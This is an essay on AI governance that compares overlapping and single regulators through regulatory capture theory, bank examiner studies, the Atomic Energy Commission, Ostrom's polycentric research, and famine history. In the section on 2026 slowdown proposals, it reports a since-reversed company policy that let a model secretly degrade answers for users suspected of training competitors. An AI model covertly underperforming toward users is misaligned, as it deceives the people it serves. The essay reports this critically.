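Suppose a developer could win over three overseers for $10 million, $20 million and $30 million respectively. If each can block a release on its own, the developer has to win over all three for $60 million, which is three times the $20 million it would cost to win over a single overseer of average resistance. If the developer can choose which of the three examines it, it needs only the cheapest, at $10 million, or half the cost of the single overseer.

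Overseers who answer to different people are especially hard to win over together. Estache and Martimort's *Politics, transaction costs, and the design of regulatory institutions* urged economists to treat a government as many bodies, each with its own constituency and tools. A governor may want the jobs that a data center brings, and a federal official may want a lead over China. Neither goal will sway a state attorney general who won office by promising to protect consumers. But if one politician can dismiss all three, the developer only has to persuade that politician.

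Overlap also exposes favoritism. If one agency passes a model and another finds that it helps users make a pathogen, people will ask what the first agency missed. A lone regulator's leniency is much harder to detect because nobody has a second result to compare it with. Overlap also lets an employee or competitor take a complaint to another agency if the first does not act on it.

The early American telephone industry shows the value and limits of a second authority. AT&T refused to connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines until the Justice Department challenged it, and in 1913 it agreed to connect everyone. The next year Congress created the Federal Trade Commission, whose antitrust powers largely overlapped with the department's. *Multiregulation in developing countries* (Aubert and Laffont, 2000) notes that a new bureau inside the department could have handled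 the extra work, and suggests that Congress wanted competition between the two enforcers to limit their discretion. But both enforcers got their powers from Congress, so having two did not help once AT&T had successfully lobbied Congress. In 1921 Congress exempted AT&T's purchases of other telephone companies from antitrust law, and a wave of acquisitions followed.

### Why a divided regulator is harder to bribe

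The French economists Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed mathematically that splitting regulation can reduce capture even when every regulator is selfish. In models of this kind, a well-meaning legislature sets a firm's prices but cannot see its costs. The firm earns extra profit whenever the legislature thinks its costs are higher than they are. The argument runs as follows:

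1. A regulator may find evidence that the firm's costs are low, and can either report it or hide it.
2. The firm will pay for silence, up to the profit that silence preserves.
3. To keep the regulator honest, the legislature has to offer a reward for reporting that is at least as large as the bribe.
4. If two regulators each look for a different part of the evidence, neither knows what the other has found, so neither knows how much its own silence is worth to the firm.
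5. A regulator who wants to be sure of a deal must therefore ask for a bribe low enough that the firm would accept it in every case, and a smaller reward is enough to prevent it.

Suppose the firm keeps $10 million in extra profit if the legislature sees no evidence, $4 million if it sees one of two pieces, and nothing if it sees both. A single regulator who has both pieces can demand $10 million for silence. If two regulators each look for one piece, the silence of one who finds it is worth $6 million to the firm if the other has found nothing, and $4 million if the other has found its piece and reports it. A cautious regulator asks for $4 million. Rewards of $4 million each, or $8 million in total, are then enough to keep both honest, whereas a single regulator would need $10 million.

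The saving depends on that caution. A $4 million reward would not stop a regulator from demanding $6 million and reporting the evidence if the firm refused. Each regulator must also keep its findings and deals to itself. If the regulators bargained with the firm together, they would be in the same position as a single regulator. Aubert and Laffont noted that a related argument for having several regulators also fails if they collude. The legislature must also be honest and keep its promises, and the telephone law of 1921 shows that this is not guaranteed.

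The same reasoning applies to evidence that a model is dangerous. If one agency tests for biological risks and another for loss of control, neither knows exactly how much its silence is worth to the developer. But splitting the tests may hide dangers that only someone who sees all the results would notice.

### Two examiners for the same bank

American banking provides unusually good evidence on overlapping regulators. A state-chartered bank answers to its state's banking department and to a federal regulator, which is the Federal Reserve for members of the Federal Reserve System and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for other banks. Both examiners apply the same rules and rate the bank from 1 (little concern) to 5 (extreme concern). Before the Riegle Act of 1994, most of these banks faced both examiners every year. To reduce paperwork, the act let the two regulators alternate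 examinations, with one every 12 months, or every 18 for small banks.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation as a natural experiment. Comparisons of regulators usually reveal little, because weak banks may seek out lenient ones. Here the calendar decided who examined a bank, so the study could compare the same bank's ratings under both regulators. It covered 1996 to 2010 and included only banks that began a cycle with a rating of 1 or 2, because weaker banks did not qualify for rotation. If the two regulators had been equally strict, each would have made about half of the rating changes.

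| Banks | Share of downgrades from federal examiners | Share of upgrades from federal examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Federal Reserve System | 73% | 35% |
| Other state banks | 60% | 46% |
| All | 62% | 45% |

Agarwal and colleagues reported that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. The gap was largest for management quality, the part of the rating that leaves examiners the most discretion. Under federal supervision, banks also held more capital, reported more bad loans and earned less, while their lending grew at the same rate.

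Later events suggest that state examiners were too lenient, rather than that federal examiners were too harsh. A bank was about 40 percent more likely to get into serious trouble if the past gap between its federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger. States with larger gaps also had more bank failures. These are correlations, and in the abstract of the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal and colleagues say only that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

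State examiners became about 50 percent more lenient relative to federal ones when their state's unemployment rose by one standard deviation. States that spent more on training and had more experienced examiners were stricter. Agarwal and colleagues wrote in a 2012 draft that capture could explain some of the leniency, but in the later version they found no support for corruption or revolving doors. States whose examiners more often moved to jobs in finance were stricter.

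Officials can be captured without being corrupt. One who goes easy on a bank to save local jobs still serves the bank's interests. A government that depends on AI companies for growth, or for a lead over a rival country, could become lenient in the same way. The temptation would be strongest in a recession or a crisis, when mistakes might also do the most harm.

The change of 1994 suggests that the study is not evidence against overlap, though it can look that way. After examiners began taking turns, ratings improved and banks reported fewer bad loans than similar banks whose supervision had not changed. Two examiners every year had evidently been stricter than one at a time, which is consistent with the price example. A bank examined by both at once has to satisfy the stricter one, but when they alternate, the lenient examiner can raise a rating that the strict one has just lowered. Agarwal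 and colleagues warned that shared oversight can dilute the stricter regulator's control, and said that their findings could not show whether having competing regulators is best.

### Shopping for a regulator and shifting the blame

Some financial companies could choose a more lenient regulator. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form, which moved it under the Office of Thrift Supervision, after its previous regulators had begun to question its property appraisals and some of its riskier loans. Agarwal and colleagues also found that more new banks entered the states with the most lenient supervisors. Such regulator shopping can lead regulators to compete by lowering their standards if they need the companies' business. The Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from the companies it supervised, and Washington Mutual alone provided more than a tenth of its income.

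A second regulator that cannot act alone adds much less protection than it appears to. Washington Mutual's failure in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. A Senate investigation blamed it largely on delays in correcting the bank's problems while the Office of Thrift Supervision and the FDIC argued over its supervision. The FDIC would have had to cover depositors' losses and could see trouble coming, but it could not act promptly because it was not the bank's main regulator.

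Overseers can also give conflicting orders or each leave a problem for another to handle. When Britain privatized its water companies in 1989, one agency became responsible for prices and others for water quality and the environment. Aubert and Laffont reported that the agencies often sent conflicting and unclear signals about investment. When something goes wrong, each agency can say that another held the decisive power, whereas a single regulator can shift the blame less easily.

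Shopping for a lenient regulator is a smaller problem where each authority controls access to its own market. An AI company cannot escape the European Union's rules on the models it sells there by moving its headquarters. Rules on training are easier to avoid, because a developer can rent a data center in a more lenient country. Competition among regulators also does not always lead to the lowest standard. Most of the largest U.S. banks chose national charters despite the stricter supervision, partly to avoid the inconvenience of dealing with a different regulator in every state.

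### The Atomic Energy Commission

Nuclear energy shows what can happen when one body holds the dangerous material, promotes its use and judges its safety. The idea began in March 1946, when a group working under Dean Acheson, a State Department official, and David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all uranium mines, enrichment plants and other operations that could lead to a bomb. Countries could carry out safer activities under license.

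The Acheson-Lilienthal report rejected a simpler treaty under which countries would run their own nuclear plants and admit inspectors, because inspectors would have to judge whether a legal plant had an illegal purpose. If only the international authority could run such plants, the existence of a national one would prove a violation. The report also proposed that the authority do its own research, so that its staff would know at least as much as anyone trying to evade it. This is a serious argument for combining development with oversight, and it applies to AI, where regulators struggle to keep up with developers.

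The plan's main check on abuse was to spread the authority's plants among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have plants of their own with which to respond. The seizure would also give other countries months of warning before the government could build a bomb.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a modified version to the United Nations that June. He added automatic punishment for violators and insisted that no country could veto it. The United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto, and the negotiations failed. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, so it might have refused any version. The episode suggests that a country that is behind in AI will be reluctant to accept a monopoly designed by the leading country.

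The United States then created a monopoly at home. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ownership of the country's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. The AEC also built the weapons and controlled nearly all information about them. Congress gave one joint committee authority over all nuclear matters, and that committee came to support nuclear power as strongly as the AEC did.

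A 1954 law first made commercial nuclear power possible, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*. That agency later took over safety, but at the time the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both encourage companies to build reactors and decide whether those reactors were safe. Critics called this a conflict of interest and said the AEC was putting promotion first, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

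Much of the record supports the critics. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission's own safety advisers reported that they lacked the information to be sure that Fermi 1, a reactor proposed near Detroit, would be safe. The commission approved its construction anyway and kept the report from the public. Congress responded the next year by requiring the advisers to publish their reports. Labor unions sued over the permit, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without harming anyone. In the mid-1960s a commission study estimated that the worst possible accident at a large reactor could kill about 45,000 people, compared with 3,400 in an earlier study of a smaller reactor. The commission did not release the later study until 1973.

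Secrecy also protected the Atomic Energy Commission from embarrassment. In 1947 a commission official told staff to keep documents on human radiation experiments secret if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. Such misuse is easier when one agency controls the information, because outsiders cannot tell whether a secret protects the country or only the agency.

Uranium miners suffered more from a gap between authorities than from the Atomic Energy Commission's monopoly. The AEC, the states and the Public Health Service all knew the mines were dangerous. The AEC, which bought the ore, had the capacity to act but held that it had no legal power over conditions in the mines. The states had that power but few inspectors, and the Public Health Service, which began studying the miners in 1950, could not order anyone to ventilate a mine. The Labor Department did not set a federal limit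 on radon exposure until 1967, and hundreds of miners died of lung cancer.

In other cases the AEC used its position to keep other authorities out. Minnesota tried to set much stricter limits on radioactive releases from a new power plant, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1971 that only the commission could regulate such releases. That year, public pressure led the AEC to propose far tighter limits of its own, and another appeals court ruled that it had to take environmental harm seriously when it licensed reactors. The courts were a more effective check than the AEC's own advisers had been because the commission could not overrule them.

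The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to reform itself. It separated the staff who regulated reactors from the rest in 1961 and moved them to a different site in 1963, but both groups still answered to the same commissioners. In 1973 the AEC itself asked for a legal separation. According to Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the AEC's present-day successor agencies, President Ford signed the act abolishing the commission on October 11, 1974, and two new agencies took over in January 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) became responsible for safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration for promotion.

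Even after this change, a presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found traces of the old promotional outlook in the NRC and said that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. The AEC's defenders can point out that no commercial reactor accident killed a member of the public while the AEC existed. The worst documented harm came from the mines and weapons tests, where the government was the customer or the operator.

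### How far the comparison with AI goes

A single national AI project would closely resemble the Atomic Energy Commission. It would control a scarce physical input, work largely in secret, and answer to officials whose success depended on the technology they were supposed to judge. A milder conflict of interest already exists, since the federal office that tests AI models belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business.

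Unlike an AI regulator today, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began with a monopoly and later let companies in, so at first it knew more than the companies it regulated. AI companies already know more than the government, so an AI regulator is more likely to depend on the industry for its knowledge, whereas the AEC's main problem was its enthusiasm for its own program. Nuclear material is also hard to produce and cannot be copied, but model weights can be, so a government that owned all the AI chips in its territory could still lose a model's weights to one thief.

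Supporters of central control can argue that the nuclear monopoly slowed the spread of the bomb. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. For many years the United States supplied most of the enriched uranium for reactors in allied countries and could demand promises of peaceful use in return. But the monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb in 1949 or Britain in 1952. The nonproliferation treaty, international inspections and American military guarantees also discouraged other countries, so nobody can say how much of the restraint came from control over materials.

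However much control over nuclear materials limited the spread of weapons, it did not require the agency promoting nuclear power to also regulate its safety. The United States kept strict control of fissile material after it split those two roles in 1974 by breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission. Since then, only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built their first bombs, and South Africa dismantled its weapons. Promotion may have helped the bomb spread, since the American program of sharing civilian nuclear technology trained scientists in dozens of countries. The best nuclear precedent for AI is therefore strict control of the dangerous input, with a separate body in charge of safety.

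### Whether the 2026 slowdown proposals are capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In September, Sacks had argued that product liability should discipline AI companies and that the government should not set up an approval regime (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). He thought the companies were free to slow down without asking for anything in return. He also said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

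Some supporters of AI regulation also object to AI companies writing the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He objected to letting the industry police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wanted regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Because both accept the need for rules, their objection doesn't support leaving the industry alone.

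The costs of a slowdown could favor the leading companies. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in sales would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while one with $200 million would spend 10%. A compute threshold reduces this problem by exempting small developers. It does less for a company about to reach the frontier, the competitor the leaders have most reason to fear.

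Critics also say that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up, according to an NPR report, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026). The effect depends on which companies the rule binds. Suppose a developer is six months behind the leader, and the leader has to wait 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next. If only models beyond the existing frontier trigger the wait, the follower can keep working and may halve the gap. If every company has to wait whenever its own models improve significantly, the leader keeps its six-month lead. Leading companies that agree to slow down together could also avoid expensive competition, and chatbot subscribers filed a lawsuit in September based partly on that suspicion.

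In his July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski accepted that advanced AI could enable biological weapons but argued that a few companies were using safety to decide who may work at the frontier. He cited an Anthropic policy under which the company could secretly degrade a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objected that the company had assumed the decision was its own to make, writing that "good intentions are not a governance system." He proposed a publicly and privately funded research commons with enough compute to work at the frontier.

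Such a commons would give independent scientists the means to find errors that companies miss or hide. If it also released powerful models, it would add another actor with a right to proceed, and its members' good intentions would not amount to a governance system any more than Anthropic's do. Konwinski's example also partly supports legislation, because Anthropic did not need a law to restrict its competitors' use of its model, and a law could have forbidden it to do so in secret.

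A rule can be good even if companies gain from it, as seat belt manufacturers do from seat belt laws. But a company's potential gain does give legislators a reason to check each provision for features that benefit incumbents without making anyone safer. Amodei's outline does fairly well on this test, because it would let states set stricter rules and would leave companies open to lawsuits. Some of its supporters, such as Lifland, have no company to protect. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October did worse, since Hashim judged it much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act. Sacks's charge covers only companies using regulation against competitors, but companies can also capture regulation by keeping it weak.

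Under liability, his alternative, many judges and juries decide the cases, so a company would find them much harder to win over than one agency. The European Union has chosen this approach for products in general, and its strict liability rules start on December 9, 2026. But a court usually acts after the harm has occurred, and a company can pay no more than it owns. Liability is therefore a poor check on a model that helps start a pandemic, though it works well for one that gives bad financial advice. A government could use liability for ordinary harm and require approval for the few models that might cause a catastrophe.

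A power to block models would create an opportunity for capture that does not exist now. If an agency favored one company, it could approve that company's dangerous models, but state regulators with their own blocking power could still stop their release. If the agency instead blocked a competitor's safe model, additional overseers would not help, because none of them could order its release. The competitor would need a court that could overturn the refusal before the favored company moved further ahead.

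## How polycentric and monocentric systems have performed

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana University, spent much of her career testing whether many small authorities serve people worse than one large one. Her husband Vincent had helped raise the question in the 1961 paper on metropolitan government. Her studies of police departments and irrigation canals are among the most direct comparisons of the two arrangements, and she won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on how communities govern shared resources.

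### Police departments in American cities

In the 1960s and 1970s, reformers wanted to merge police departments because they expected large forces to be cheaper and more professional than small ones. The Bloomington researchers could not assign police forces to neighborhoods at random, so they looked for neighborhoods with similar residents but different police.

When Indianapolis merged with the county around it, some towns in the county kept their own services, which made the first test possible. Elinor Ostrom and Gordon Whitaker compared three of those towns with three similar city neighborhoods and surveyed residents about their experiences with the police. The town forces did better on most measures and about as well on the rest, according to Reason's *Centralized Policing Is the Wrong Solution*.

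Ostrom and Whitaker's *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness* then compared three Black neighborhoods in Chicago with two Black villages nearby that had their own small police departments. Elinor Ostrom later recalled that the villagers got service at least as good as the city residents did, although Chicago spent about 14 times as much.

The Chicago study also explained why a large department's average rating can hide poor service to one group. In a 1966 national survey, 36 percent of the poorest Black residents of central cities gave the police the top rating for paying attention to complaints, but only 8 percent of the richest did. Among white residents of the same cities, the figure rose with income from 47 to 64 percent. Professional standards did not solve the problem, because departments applied the standards to themselves. In 1964 the Los Angeles police, widely considered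 a model of professionalism, received 121 complaints of excessive force. They upheld 21, but none of the officers received the penalty set for the offense.

The group repeated its comparisons in St. Louis, Grand Rapids and Nashville. It found no large centralized department in these cities that outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighborhoods across several measures. It then surveyed policing in 80 metropolitan areas. The most efficient departments in areas with many departments got more from the same staff and equipment than the most efficient ones in areas with few. But for radio communication and crime laboratories, areas did better when a few producers served everyone. Laboratories need expensive equipment and do the same work wherever the evidence comes from, whereas patrol officers benefit from knowing a neighborhood.

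The survey also found that two departments rarely provided the same service to the same people. The police studies are therefore good evidence for having many departments, each with its own territory, but weak evidence about overlapping authorities that can correct one another. People also choose where to live, and those who choose a small town may be easier to police or more easily satisfied with their police.

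A small jurisdiction can abuse its power, as later happened in St. Louis County. In 2015 the US Justice Department found that Ferguson, one of the county's about 90 municipalities, had used its police and court to raise money from fines, mostly at the expense of Black residents. Neighboring police departments had no authority to stop this, but the federal government did, and its investigation led to a court-supervised agreement to reform Ferguson's police department.

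Many American cities adopted community policing, in which officers work closely with residents, partly in the spirit of the Bloomington findings. Boettke, Lemke and Palagashvili (2015), in *Re-evaluating community policing in a polycentric system*, accepted later evidence that it had been generally ineffective and often unsustainable. They blamed the interplay of federal, state and local agencies, which led police to put federal priorities ahead of local ones, adopt military equipment and tactics, and neglect their partnerships with residents. On this account, federal programs changed what formally independent departments worked on. A skeptic could reply that community policing may not reduce crime much, whoever sets the priorities. Either way, formal independence did not guarantee that a local department would answer to local people.

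### Irrigation canals in Nepal

Irrigation can be measured more objectively than police work. In Nepal, farmers have built and run many irrigation systems, while a government agency runs others. The Bloomington group and its Nepalese colleagues extracted data from 135 case studies, then visited 80 systems to check the data and fill gaps. They eventually had data on 183 farmer-managed systems and 48 agency-managed ones.

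Elinor Ostrom reported in *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital* that farmer-managed systems generally did better than agency-managed ones on the condition of the canals, the share of water that reached the far end, and the number of crops grown on the same land each year. She found that 53 percent of the farmer-managed systems reliably delivered enough water to the far end, compared with 11 percent of the agency-managed ones.

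Farmers might have done well only because their systems were small, so the researchers added larger farmer-managed systems and smaller agency-managed ones. The difference remained, even after they accounted for slope and other physical features. They could not rule out every difference between the sites. For instance, an agency may take on places where farmers have already tried and failed, which would make its management look worse than it is.

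The agency's systems did worse even though most had steel gates and cement-lined canals. The linings helped because less water leaked out on the way to the far end. Permanent structures at the canal's intake did harm, which Elinor Ostrom attributed to how they changed relations among the farmers. A traditional dam of mud and wood needs frequent rebuilding, and the farmers near the intake can't supply enough labor on their own, so they have to share water with downstream farmers to get their help. A concrete structure removes that need, so the farmers near the intake can flood their own fields first. The downstream farmers lost influence because nobody needed their labor, even though the rules hadn't changed.

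These results favor local control, which is different from polycentric control. A single farmers' association may have the final say over its canal, which makes control of that canal monocentric even if the country has hundreds of such associations. Research on forests also points to the value of local involvement. One study found no statistical difference in vegetation density between 76 legally protected government forests and 87 public, private and communal forests used for various purposes. Other studies in the same research program found that forests were in better condition where local users monitored them more. Who monitored a forest, and how often, seems to have mattered more than whether it was officially protected.

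An experiment in rural Colombia suggests that rules imposed from outside can work less well than letting people talk to each other. Researchers asked villagers to decide how much time to spend harvesting from an imaginary forest, where everyone earned more if everyone held back. Some groups could talk between rounds. Others faced a rule that limited harvesting to the best level for the group, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round and a fine for violations. The groups with the rule harvested more than those that could talk. Stricter enforcement might have reversed the result, so the experiment is evidence only against weakly enforced central rules.

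### What reviews of the research have found

McGinnis, Baldwin and Thiel concluded in 2020 that there is little evidence directly comparing polycentric government with its alternatives. They used American health care as an example of a polycentric system that performs poorly. Employers, private insurers, the states and several federal programs pay for care under partly shared rules. The United States spends about 18 percent of its GDP on health, far more than other rich countries, yet Americans live several years less. Diet, guns and road deaths explain part of the gap in life expectancy. But having many payers adds to administrative costs, and each payer can save money by shifting a patient's bill to another. The payers take account of one another, as the definition of polycentricity requires, but often in ways that hurt patients.

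*Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 179 empirical articles and analyzed 112 of them closely. Many case studies found that polycentric arrangements helped communities use resources sustainably or adapt to change, though often only when the governing bodies had good ways to coordinate. Others found the arrangements ineffective or harmful, and the problems they documented fall into six groups.

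| How polycentric systems go wrong | Studies that found it | Evidence on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination becomes expensive | At least 12 | Costs can fall when agencies combine their expertise with local knowledge |
| Nobody is clearly responsible | At least 8 | Depends on how new bodies fit into existing government |
| Weaker groups are left out | At least 7 | Several studies found that the public saw decisions as more legitimate when local people took part |
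| Powerful interests use the system for private gain | At least 4 | At least 2 discussed how several bodies might prevent capture |
| Vested interests and vetoes block change | Several | Having several institutions can also help to get around a stalemate |
| One body's decisions harm others | At least 2 | Little studied |

The counts in the table do not show how common each problem is, because researchers chose the cases that interested them. Only 33 of the articles stated a hypothesis in advance. Most articles covered two years or less, too short to show whether a system learns from its mistakes. Few gave enough information about local conditions to explain why one system succeeded and another failed.

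The longer studies in the review found both improvement and decline. In Maine, lobster fishers could change their rules in response to results. In Nova Scotia, where fishers had less opportunity to do so, governance declined over time. On Australia's Great Barrier Reef, a polycentric system gradually worsened through small, unplanned changes. Several decision centers make learning possible, but someone must notice a failure and have the power to change the rule that caused it.

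### Whether central power makes disaster more likely

Two systems can perform equally well on average while one of them has far worse failures. People who distrust monocentric systems often make this narrower claim, that such systems vary more and that their worst results are worse. The reason is statistical. Suppose that *n* regions each choose a policy, and that the results vary around the average with a standard deviation of σ. If the correlation between any two regions' results is ρ, the standard deviation of the national result is

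σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If 25 regions choose separately and their results are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 5 points, the national result has a standard deviation of only 1 point, because good and bad choices mostly cancel out. If one center chooses for everyone, the standard deviation is the full 5 points. Assuming a normal distribution, the probability of a national loss of 10 points or more is then about 2.3 percent. If the 25 regions choose separately but copy one another enough to produce a correlation of 0.2, the probability is about 1 in 60,000. A gain of 10 points or more becomes equally rare, so a country that divides its decisions also gives up almost all chance of a very large success.

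Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tested whether individual rulers affect economic growth. Leaders often lose power because the economy is doing badly, so comparing growth before and after any change of leader would confuse cause and effect. Jones and Olken therefore looked only at leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They had enough data on 57 of these leaders. If leaders made no difference, growth should have changed no more after a death than around any other date.

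Growth did change more, sometimes rising and sometimes falling. A difference of one standard deviation in leader quality changed annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. Over 20 years, an economy growing at 3.5 percent a year doubles, while one growing at 2 percent expands by only about half. The effect was strongest under autocrats with few constraints, and Jones and Olken found no clear effect in democracies. In their best-known example, China's growth averaged about 1.7 percent a year under Mao Zedong and 6.4 percent after his death.

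This is good evidence for the claim about variance, but 57 deaths spread over several kinds of government make a small sample. An autocrat's death can also set off a succession struggle, which would disturb growth even if the dead leader's policies had made no difference. The finding applies to unusually fast growth as well as unusually slow growth. South Korea and Singapore, for example, grew extremely fast under rulers who faced few checks.

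Imam and Temple, in *Political Institutions and Output Collapses* (2023), studied the lower tail directly. They classified countries in five-year periods by their growth and by whether they were democratic, then estimated how often countries moved from each combination to the others. Democracies were more likely to sustain growth. Under autocracy, collapses in output lasted longer, and stagnation could turn into collapse. Small differences in persistence have large effects. If a collapse has a 50 percent chance of continuing into the next five-year period, it lasts ten years on average, and if the chance is 75 percent, it lasts twenty. (These two percentages are illustrations, not Imam and Temple's estimates.)

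Autocracies are also poorer on average, more often at war and more dependent on oil and minerals, all of which make output less stable. An economic collapse can also bring down a democracy, and the later years of the collapse then count against the autocracy that replaced it. However, some collapses in autocracies are probably worse than official statistics show. Luis Martínez compared countries' official growth figures with satellite measurements of their light at night and estimated in 2022 that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35 percent.

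### Famine and the flow of bad news

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine. A government that faces elections and a free press hears about starvation early and has a strong reason to act. Preventing a famine is usually cheap, because even a severe one threatens only a small part of the population, and the state can give those people paid work or food. The Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, killed two to three million people. India has had no famine on that scale since independence, despite serious droughts and deep poverty.

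China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 16.5 million and 45 million people. It followed the Great Leap Forward, in which Mao's government moved peasants into communes and demanded enormous harvests. Local officials, competing for approval, exaggerated their harvests, and the state took its share of the grain based on those reports. When the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the policy in the summer of 1959, Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against others who shared his doubts. People who knew the truth had learned that they would be punished for reporting it, and the state continued to export grain.

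The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared showed in 2015 that China still had enough food on average to avoid a severe famine. Death rates were higher in the rural regions that produced more food per person, but only in the famine years. They argue that the government set each region's quota from past production and could not adjust it when the harvest fell short, so the productive regions lost the most. Death rates also differed greatly between provinces, partly because some provincial leaders enforced the policy more zealously than others. Those leaders had discretion but were not independent decision centers, because the central government could remove any of them.

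Sen's critics have found exceptions to his claim. Drought in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966 and 1967 caused deaths that some of them call a famine. In 2002 hundreds or perhaps thousands of people starved in Malawi, which had an elected government, after the authorities had sold the national grain reserve. Three years later the elected president of Niger dismissed reports of famine in his country. Sen's defenders can answer that these governments were not fully functioning democracies, but if every famine disqualifies the government that allowed it, no famine could disprove the claim. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that elected governments have sometimes let thousands starve but none in the modern era has presided over a famine on China's scale.

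Sen also argued against judging a system only by its disasters. In 1989, he and Jean Drèze pointed out that India's ordinary death rate was 12 per thousand people a year, while China's was 7. In India's population of 781 million, that difference meant about 3.9 million extra deaths a year. Over eight years, this came to about 31 million deaths, roughly as many as in China's famine. China's centralized state had greatly improved basic health care and nutrition, while Indian newspapers and voters reacted much more strongly to famine than to everyday malnutrition. Democracy seems to have protected Indians from famine without bringing their ordinary death rate down to China's.

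### Where central coordination worked and division failed

Smallpox eradication is probably the greatest success of a centrally planned international program. In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) intensified its campaign, the disease was still endemic in 31 countries and infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Eradication requires success everywhere, because one remaining source of infection can restart the spread. If 31 countries each had an independent 98 percent chance of eliminating the disease, the chance that all would succeed would be about 53 percent. A central program could send staff and vaccine to wherever the campaign was failing.

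The WHO could not order any country to take part in the smallpox eradication campaign. National health services did most of the work, the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States contributed staff and money during the Cold War. One of the campaign's most important methods was improvised locally in late 1966, when a team in eastern Nigeria that was short of vaccine tried vaccinating only the people around each outbreak, which stopped transmission. The campaign is better evidence for central coordination than for central command, because it had a common goal, common reporting and a small central staff while many governments kept their own authority.

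After smallpox was eradicated, governments centralized the remaining stocks of the virus. In 1978 it had escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer who worked in the building. By 1984 the dozens of laboratories that had held samples had destroyed them or handed them over, leaving two official collections, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. WHO teams inspect both. Centralization left fewer places where an accident could happen, but two powerful governments kept the virus, and other countries have not been able to make them destroy it. In 1996 the WHO's member states agreed that the stocks would be destroyed in 1999, but they have postponed the destruction ever since.

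Poland's old parliament is the classic example of giving too many people the power to block decisions. Under the liberum veto, any deputy could block a bill and end the session, which also canceled everything the session had already passed. A deputy first used it to end a session in 1652. If each of 170 deputies independently objected to one bill in a hundred, only 18 percent of bills would pass. In practice, about a third of the parliaments between 1573 and 1763 passed no laws, and in the last thirty of those years only one parliament passed any.

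The veto also let foreign powers keep Poland weak cheaply. Overlapping authorities are harder to capture when a company needs permission from all of them, but someone who wants to block a decision needs to win over only one. Russia and Prussia repeatedly paid Polish deputies to obstruct reforms, including a larger army. Poland abolished the veto in 1791, after its neighbors had already taken part of its territory, and by 1795 they had divided the rest. Other causes included Poland's elected kings, its nobles' resistance to taxes, and its position between three expanding empires, but the veto seems to have been an especially effective way to stop the country from reforming its institutions.

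The United States had a milder version of the problem under its first constitution, which required all thirteen states to agree before Congress could tax imports. Rhode Island blocked one such tax in 1782 and New York blocked another a few years later, which left the government unable to pay its debts. The constitution of 1787 created a stronger center, but it also let three-quarters of the states amend it for all of them. Poland and the early United States both suffered from rules that let one participant block any change to those rules.

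### What carries over to AI

Police departments and canal associations resemble AI regulators more than AI developers. Each is responsible for a particular area, and when one performs badly, most of the harm stays there. The Bloomington studies therefore give some support to letting states and countries keep their own AI overseers, but almost no guidance on how many companies should build frontier models. That support is limited even for overseers, because small police departments do well partly because they know the local streets, while a frontier model is the same in Ohio as in California. Testing a model for biological dangers is closer to the work of a crime laboratory, which the police studies found worth sharing. Several authorities could still decide what to do with the results.

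The formula for the national result holds only if harm stays local. When 25 regions choose separately, one region's bad policy reduces the national average by a twenty-fifth of the damage. If one of five AI developers releases a model that helps someone start a pandemic, the other four do not dilute the harm. Preventing such a release is more like eradicating smallpox than like policing, because a single failure anywhere is enough to defeat the effort.

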